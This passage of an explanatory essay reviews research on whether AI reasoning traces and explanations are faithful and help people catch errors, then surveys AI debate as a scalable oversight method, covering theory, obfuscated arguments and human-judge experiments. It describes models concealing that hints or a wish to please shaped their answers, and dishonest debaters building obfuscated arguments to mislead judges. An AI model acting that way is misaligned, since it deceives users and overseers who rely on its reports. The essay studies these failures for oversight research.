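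These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what most users read.

Hints are also an artificial kind of influence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of an ordinary trace matters. They cut the trace off just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

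A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after the model adds a.

In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice in almost the same words. The first check made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. A reader could not have told from the wording which check mattered. AI judges that tried to pick out the important steps did better than chance, but much worse than they could have done using the measurements.

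Few steps mattered much, and on easy problems often none did. When Du and colleagues switched on the smallest model's thinking mode, which makes it write a long trace, the share of responses already likely at the first step to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. The models were small and the problems mathematical, so the pattern may differ elsewhere. But *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found something similar in nine open-weight models, which often settled on an answer and then kept writing what looked like reasoning toward it.

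These models' training may be part of the reason. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers in the right format and didn't directly assess the content of the trace. A trace had to be useful to the model, but it didn't have to be a sound argument or an accurate record.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that a model's explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer similar questions. For example, if the chatbot says it advised against surgery because the meniscus is worn, one might predict different advice for a young athlete with a fresh tear. The paper measures this benefit as the simulatability gain, which is the accuracy of the predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026),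 models tried to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. Their success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Young, by contrast, found that a model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. These results are compatible because a model can identify which facts would change its answer without disclosing that a hint changed it. A reader may therefore learn the medical reasons for a model's advice from its explanation without learning that the advice was also shaped by a tendency to please the user.

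Readers may also misread a trace that is faithful. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people traces for simple math problems and asked which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. A later sentence counted as depending on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one changed what the model wrote there. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

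People who fail this test may still follow the argument, even though they can't tell which words influenced what the model wrote. In the paper's example, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice is the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the remark changed what the model wrote next, but no reader would call it a reason to believe anything about sprints.

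### The argument that explanations expose errors

An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. If it makes mistakes visible, people can use it to catch wrong answers whatever its origin. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Explanations of wrong answers usually contain a flaw that explanations of right answers lack.
2. Readers notice these flaws, and seldom see flaws that aren't there.
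3. Readers who notice a flaw become less willing to accept the answer.
4. When readers notice no flaw, the explanation doesn't make them much more willing to accept a wrong answer.
5. So people who read explanations accept fewer wrong answers, without rejecting many more right ones.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the second premise on 800 people. Each person saw one moral situation, shown as a picture with text, and read an AI's judgment about it along with the AI's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning traces intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

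Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the cases where the reasoning was intact. Confident wording lowered the overall reporting rate from 47.0% to 40.5%. Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models had produced on their own and found that missing steps were the most common error. Readers are therefore most likely to encounter the kind of error they are worst at noticing. This kind matters in the case of the woman's knee, where the chatbot's explanation leaves out which patients the trial excluded.

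The third premise has more support. Participants who noticed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.08 for those who missed it. Those who missed it agreed about as much as people who had read intact reasoning (4.21). Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike a verdict have more reason to look for mistakes.

People can be excellent at finding errors under good conditions. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people short arithmetic, factual and logic problems with reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. When the reasoning was a plain sequence of steps, participants located an inserted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of correct traces. When the reasoning set out a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% of errors and wrongly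 reported one in 19.2% of correct traces. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format overall (26%, against 22% for plain steps).

With so few participants, the differences between formats are uncertain. The traces averaged about four steps, and the problems included everything a reader needed to check them. Premise 2 is plausible for such problems, but much less plausible for medical advice based on trials the reader hasn't seen.

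### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues studied how people respond to an argument as a whole by having participants think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. Participants then asked ChatGPT for more explanation, for sources or for reasons its answer might be wrong. After these follow-up prompts, they changed their answers in only 3 of 47 tasks, though their confidence rose in 19.

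Checking sources did help some participants. In one question, they had to work out how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked a source and found the mistake.

In the experiment that followed, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of an AI called Theta. Theta was right on half of them. Its responses came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Kim and colleagues had produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and also why the wrong answer was correct. The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

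| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

The low figures for wrong answers are partly due to the questions used. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

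Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11.0 points when it was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong, though Kim and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the two increases. Participants also seemed unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Without sources, they rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less curious. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. These results count against premise 4, because an explanation makes a reader who hasn't spotted a flaw more willing to accept the answer and less inclined to keep looking.

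Sources alone had a different effect, raising agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may already be more careful, and the links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's links sometimes aren't.

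Adding an explanation to the sources helped when Theta was right and hurt when it was wrong. If these effects held at any level of accuracy, adding explanations would help people overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Current systems are more accurate than that on most kinds of factual questions. A developer who wants users to be right as often as possible could reasonably include explanations, even though they make the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

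The explanations also allow a test of the first premise. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. In this set, a contradiction always meant a wrong answer, but finding none was only weak evidence of a right one. Of the 21 explanations without a contradiction, 12 were for right answers, so a reader who catches every contradiction and starts out 50% confident in an answer should rise only to 57% when she finds none.

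Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. This improvement comes from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. About 70% of participants still accepted the self-contradictory explanation. Participants were correct about 27% of the time when a wrong answer came with no explanation, so a self-contradictory explanation was only slightly better than none.

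### The false-trust experiment

Factual questions give a reader little to check except the facts, but anyone who can follow a derivation in mathematics or science can check the answer from the derivation itself. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates mathematics and science problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

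Each participant judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned people to five conditions, with 25 in each:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the leading companies show their users
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that it was correct
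- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not

Their main measure is false trust, which they calculate like this:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which differs from the share of wrong answers that people accept. The second share equals false trust times the share of all answers accepted, divided by the share of all answers that are wrong. When people saw only the answer, they accepted it 57.3% of the time, and their false trust was 47.3%. Half of all answers were wrong, so they accepted 0.473 × 0.573 ÷ 0.5, or about 54%, of the wrong ones.

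| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% | 60.4% |

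(The paper's tables disagree slightly. One of them implies that people accepted 53% of wrong answers with the answer alone and 55% with the trace.)

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This ability shows in the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The gap was at least 15 points with every kind of explanation, compared with 6 for the answer alone, and it was as large with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. False trust was highest with no explanation. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition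 in which this happened.

The two-sided explanation made people more cautious. They accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw the trace, and the two groups judged answers correctly equally often. Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm a mistake would do. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation, because most of the additional answers they rejected would be right. Accepting every answer would be correct 90% of the time. The two-sided explanation might still be better if wrongly accepting an answer could lead to needless surgery.

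Even the differences in the table may be partly due to chance, because each condition yielded only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. If these judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the 7 points between the trace and the two-sided explanation about one time in three. Chance could also account for the improvement of any single kind of explanation over the answer alone.

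The results by familiarity are even less reliable because they divide the same judgments into smaller groups, but they suggest that explanations matter more when people can't solve the problem themselves. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% of answers correctly without any explanation. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 58.9% with the trace.

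Participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanation (83.0%), which a different model had written afterwards, and least often for the trace (56.5%), the only text R1 had produced while reaching its answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that people considered R1's traces harder to understand than summaries or later explanations of them.

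People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful (55.8% correct) than when they didn't (66.7%). They also accepted far more of the answers, 86.7% against 35.6%. One possible reason is that traces were confusing when the model had struggled with the problem, so a confusing trace was a sign that the answer might be wrong. With two-sided explanations the pattern was reversed, and people judged more accurately when they found the text helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%).

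The usefulness of a two-sided explanation depends on the quality of its objections. In one of the paper's examples, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get −1 where the correct value is 1. A person could make these mistakes on any such problem, but R1 made neither. Readers can discount the objections if they notice this, but otherwise they may reject a correct answer. Unlike in a debate, no opposing AI answers the objections.

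### Explanations of a forecast

Some explanations describe another program's prediction. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. A standard method called SHAP splits each forecast into contributions from its inputs, such as the previous week's consumption. Language models then turned these contributions into short narratives of a kind that had scored well for clarity and plausibility in earlier research.

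The judges in this study were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the AI models that had also written the narratives. They made 2,730 judgments across five tasks. In one task, estimating how far off a forecast was, they were right 41.7% of the time with the numbers alone and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. The narratives produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy on any task, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

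Confidence did rise in one test, from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. Lukassen and colleagues also tried a placebo, a narrative written about a different week, which raised confidence to 3.90, not clearly less than the real narrative did. The effects are small, and the placebo's narrowly missed statistical significance, but they suggest that most of the increase came from having an explanation at all rather than from its content.

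The clearest result came from forecasts that the researchers had spoiled by giving the program false figures for past consumption, unusually low for winter and unusually high for summer. The judges recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. Narratives also slightly raised the share of sound forecasts they recognized as reliable, from 95.0% to 98.3%, so the main effect was to make the judges readier to call any forecast reliable.

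These narratives accurately described what had driven each forecast. The program had relied on last week's consumption, but that figure was false, and a smooth account of how the program used it made the result seem sensible. A faithful explanation therefore may not expose an error. It is unknown whether people would react as the AI judges did, but Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the effect on people would be larger.

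### Explanations that help and explanations that reassure

An explanation can help a reader judge an answer only if it would have looked different had the answer been wrong. The Brazilian population figures meet this condition because they don't fit the wrong answer. The placebo narratives don't meet it at all, since they had nothing to do with the forecast being judged. Most explanations fall in between. ChatGPT could write 12 explanations for wrong answers that people rated as highly as those for right ones, so the features people were rating carried almost no information about whether an answer was right.

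The difference also has to be easy enough for the reader to see. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations helped only when people could use them to verify the answer, and people did so only when it was easy enough. The other experiments fit this. People found nearly all the errors in short, self-contained step-by-step problems, but most of Kim and colleagues' participants didn't open a link that could have corrected them.

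By this standard, the most reassuring parts of the chatbot's advice about the knee are not the most useful. A paragraph on how exercise strengthens the muscles around the joint would read the same whether or not therapy was right for this patient. If the chatbot mentioned that the sham-surgery trial excluded people whose tear came from an injury, she could compare the trial with her own history in a few seconds. That detail would help her even if the model had not relied on it.

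## Debate between AI systems as a test of a claim

A chatbot that recommends physical therapy may never mention that the sham-surgery trial excluded people whose tear came from an injury. A second AI arguing for surgery would have a reason to mention it. The woman with the painful knee might then remember the tennis match, which neither AI knew about. Researchers designed debate between AI systems to bring out points like this. A debate also gives the other side a chance to answer objections, which a two-sided explanation by one model does not.

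Debate rests on the idea that a claim is justified if it survives the best available challenge. How strongly survival supports the claim depends on the challenger. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and an opponent can discredit 70% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. An answer that survives then has a 75% chance of being right, because right answers survive three times as often as wrong ones (90% versus 30%). If the opponent could discredit only 20% of wrong answers, and still 10% of right ones, survival would raise the chance to just 53%.

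### Alaska or Bali

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version as a game:

1. Two AIs see a question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which AI told her the most useful true things.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

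"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

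The judge shouldn't stop as soon as she feels sure. She might have been sure of Bali after Bob's first statement because she had forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply because she didn't know about the expedited service.

The two AIs leave out most of what they could say about vacations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. Each AI has to answer the other's previous statement. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

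The full case for an answer is like a tree of every possible objection, every reply to each objection, and so on, which is too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through the tree, but that path is evidence about the rest if the debaters are skilled. Alice wanted to win, so she chose the objection to Bali that she thought was strongest. If Bob can answer it, he could probably have answered the weaker ones. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. She can't evaluate the moves, but she can see who wins, and the winner is probably the better player.

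This inference fails if Alice overlooked a better objection, or if the judge gets the last point wrong. It also depends on Irving and colleagues' self-described central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that only experiments can show where this is true.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six random pixels of a picture named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The honest player won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name a digit, which suggests that debaters should state their answers first. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but an AI arguing in words can lie about anything the judge can't check.

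### What debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues also worked out how much an ideal debate could settle. They replaced the human with a judge who never makes mistakes but is limited to polynomial time, meaning that her time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The AIs have no such limit.

Without any help, this judge can settle the questions that computer scientists call P. With one AI to help her, she can settle those in NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that she can check quickly even if she couldn't have found it. A large sudoku is an example, because it is hard to solve but easy to check. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes if

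∃x H(q, x),

which means that there is some x, such as a completed sudoku, that the judge H accepts.

Now let an opponent reply. Alice wins if she can make a statement x that the judge still accepts whatever Bob says in reply (y):

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and computer scientists believe it includes much more. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A single list of moves doesn't prove that, because the first player needs an answer to every possible reply.

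Counting prime numbers shows how an opponent can help a judge. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers 95 below 500 and 74 above. Bob knows the second figure should be 73, so he challenges it. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks the half with the false count, and after about ten rounds one number is left. If that number is 519, Alice has to claim it is prime, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 173. With a trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

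The judge checks some additions and a single number instead of counting the primes herself. Bob makes sure that she checks the right number.

### Where people differ from the ideal judge

The result assumes an infallible judge and perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues give a long list of reasons why it may not hold for people and real AI systems:

- People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that the judge rejects.
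- The debate may depend on concepts the judge has never met. It may also grow so long that she can check each step but can't follow the whole.
- Many conclusions rest on several kinds of evidence, while a debate follows one line. One side can summarize all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, but this may not work if the evidence combines in a complicated way.
- People reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalize, so a judge can't always check a step by applying a rule.
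- Real AIs will play imperfectly, and their training might go in circles. Both might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to one that starts lying again.
- Each new statement might change the judge's mind, so that the verdict depends on where the debate stops. Researchers can test for this by asking for her opinion after every statement.

In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. This keeps debates short, and it is fair if the conclusion needs every argument. But the advice to try physical therapy for the knee rests on two trials and a recommendation from orthopedic societies, so a flaw in one of them weakens the advice without refuting it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the other side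 had overstated it.

Some questions will be too hard for any debate to settle. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an AI that admits when a question is too hard and can show why, because an AI that could win by pleading ignorance about everything would be useless.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debaters were evasive, and they used ambiguous statements whose meaning they changed later. Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter these tricks. For example, an honest debater could question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had gone since, and look for inconsistencies. (Human debaters can only approximate this, but it is easy to copy an AI.)

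They found no solution to obfuscated arguments. These are arguments too large for either side to locate the flaw, even though both know that the conclusion is wrong. A dishonest debater can build one like this:

1. Start with the false answer.
2. Find a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
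4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and keep going.

After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the answer. Neither the debater nor the honest opponent knows which claims are false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes but is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to prove that it isn't prime. The dishonest one picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without knowing where a factor lies. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

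A judge might not be fooled in this example, because the two arguments look so different. But in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no reliable difference between honest arguments and obfuscated ones.

Random checks don't help much when a large argument has a single flaw. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can justify trust in a large argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw, or if the conclusion holds unless there are many flaws.

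Debate is seriously limited as a test of a claim because experts know many things that they can't justify in steps a layperson could check. An experienced surgeon may be right that a knee will do badly after an operation, but her judgment comes from hundreds of earlier patients. If she spelled it out, the argument might be too long for even her to be sure of every step.

### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

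In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) change the opponent's job so that Bob only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw in it.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true.
3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or correct.
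4. She splits that claim in turn, and Bob estimates its parts. The judge checks whether these estimates fit the one he gave for the whole. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points, and otherwise she loses them. (She scores nothing if she called the estimate correct.)
5. They repeat this until the last round, when the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true.

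Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes more than double each round, so the latest round outweighs all the earlier ones together.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and Bob thinks there is only a 10% chance that her conclusion is right. He can give each step a probability of 97.7%, because 0.977¹⁰⁰ is about 0.1. This lets him doubt the whole argument without saying where it goes wrong. To score, Alice has to know which of his estimates are too high and which are too low. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that if she doesn't know where her own flaw is, Bob can choose estimates against which she does no better than guessing, using only about as much computing power as she does, so she gains almost nothing by lying.

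The same arithmetic creates a problem when Alice is honest. If all 100 steps are true, Bob can still give each one a probability of 97.7%. He is then nearly right about every step but badly wrong about the conclusion, and Alice can't point to a large error in any of them. The procedure therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

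An argument from independent evidence can be stable. Suppose Alice has three independent pieces of evidence, and any two of them are enough to establish her conclusion. If each piece has a 90% chance of holding up, the conclusion has a 97% chance of being established. If Bob lowers each piece's chance by 2.3 percentage points, the conclusion's chance is still 96%.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that when no stable argument exists, the procedure gives no answer rather than a false one. It may therefore be safe but not very useful. Brown-Cohen and Irving don't know how many questions have stable arguments, but proofs in which every step has to be true don't count as stable. In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but thought the procedure did not solve her original examples.

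Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows, so the two should be copies of the same model or similar ones. Training has to find the strategies that the theory describes. The judge must not be consistently biased in one direction, because Alice could choose claims that exploit the bias. Somebody also has to decide whether pieces of evidence are independent. The woman with the painful knee might count the two trials and the orthopedic societies' recommendation as three independent pieces. If the societies based their recommendation on those trials, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

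### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first experiments on whether debate helps judges in practice used reading-comprehension questions, and Carro and colleagues summarize the results. In 2022, short debates about a text did not help people answer hard questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. The debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and judges did better with debate.

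In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates between AI models. Non-expert human judges were right up to 88% of the time, and they did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger ones. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

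The difference probably arises because debaters with a hidden text can supply evidence that the judge lacks. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the judge can spot a bad argument. It is also unclear how far the results apply to questions people already have opinions about.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. These people judged whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. (The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only AI models judged those.)

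Participants gave a first verdict, went through a debate or a consultancy, and then gave a final verdict. In both procedures, GPT-4o argued for three rounds using reference sources, and participants could ask questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table splits the consultancies by whether the consultant was right, combining some of the paper's subgroups.

| Sessions | Right before | Right after |
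|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, consultant right | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultancy, consultant wrong | 60.9% | 37.4% |

Consultants moved people about as far toward falsehoods as toward truths, much as single persuaders did in the quiz experiments. The two effects almost cancel, so consultancy appears to have no effect on average. In a debate, both sides argued equally hard, and people moved somewhat toward the truth.

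Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for skeptics and for people with mainstream beliefs. Consultancy raised skeptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered the other group's from 63.4% to 56.0%. When a consultant argued against a correct first verdict, people with mainstream beliefs abandoned it 60% of the time and skeptics 39%. Skeptics may have been warier of the AI as well as of official advice, but the study can't show that.

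Debate also improved the calibration of people's confidence. The average Brier score, which is the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where 0 is perfect. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

### Unfamiliar technology and mistaken beliefs

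The unfamiliar subjects in the study by Carro and colleagues included supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. For each subject, participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then judged a more specific pair of statements, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and gave up on it.

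The main comparison uses only some of the 507 people, who took part in five separate experiments. The 92 people in the debate group read three rounds of debate but couldn't ask questions, while the 80 in the consultancy group questioned a single AI.

| Procedure and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
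| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The researchers deliberately kept the numbers of judges with correct and mistaken general beliefs about equal in the debate group. This is why judges started out less accurate than a coin toss, and it makes the 16-point improvement larger than it might be elsewhere. If 80% of judges had held the correct general belief, and judges with each belief had improved as much as they did here, accuracy would have risen by about 12 points, from 53% to 65%. If all judges had held the correct belief, accuracy would have risen by 8.5 points.

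Because fewer than half were right at first, people could also have improved by guessing. After the debate, 53 of the 92 were right, and random guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in 11. The final score therefore isn't strong evidence that debate helps.

The changes of mind are better evidence. Of the 54 people in the debate group who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer. Of the 38 who started out right, only 4 (11%) switched to the wrong one. If people had been switching at random, these rates would probably have been much closer. In the consultancy group, 16 of 39 wrong answers became right (41%) and 18 of 41 right answers became wrong (44%). People in that group changed their minds more often, but their answers didn't improve overall. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than after a debate (58% to 68%).

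After the debate, people with mistaken general beliefs were still wrong more often than right. They had more room to improve, so their larger gain doesn't mean debate works best on them. The improvements within each group were also too small to rule out chance.

In another experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate changed people's wider beliefs. Participants read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

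### Groups of judges

Several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate in different experiments, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority would have been right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in the study.

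The two kinds of vote differ by only two groups (47 right instead of 45). Comparing 65.3% with the 57.6% for single judges is also misleading, because many people in the groups came from other experiments, and some of those did better individually.

Voting is useful when judges are right more often than wrong and make different mistakes. Three judges who are each independently right 60% of the time will have a correct majority about 65% of the time. If each is right only 44% of the time, the majority will be right about 41% of the time, so voting reduces accuracy. In the weighted votes, groups in which most members held the correct general belief were right 86.1% of the time, and the other groups only 44.4%. A developer who wants to use a panel therefore needs to know something about what its members already believe.

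In one experiment, small groups discussed the debate for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

People who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were still right more often than the sample as a whole (74.0% compared with 61.3%). A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard many verdicts to do so.

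### Why consultancy is a poor baseline

Both studies conclude that debate is better than consultancy. But judges in a debate always hear a case for the right answer, while half the time judges in a consultancy hear only a case for the wrong one. Debate could therefore do better even if the debaters never exposed flaws in each other's arguments.

It also matters who chooses the answer. These consultants were right half the time, but an ordinary chatbot is right much more often on most factual questions. In the COVID-19 study, people were right 83.9% of the time with a correct consultant and 37.4% with a mistaken one. If those rates held, people would reach more correct verdicts through consultancy than through debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time.

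Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. A judge who believes everything an AI tells her will be right as often as the AI is, but she gives it no reason to be honest, because she would believe its lies too.

They propose measuring how much more an AI gains from arguing for the truth than from arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

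ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that she gives the wrong answer after hearing an AI argue for that one in a separate conversation. The two don't have to add up to 1 because they come from different conversations. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The judge who believes everything scores log 1 − log 1 = 0.

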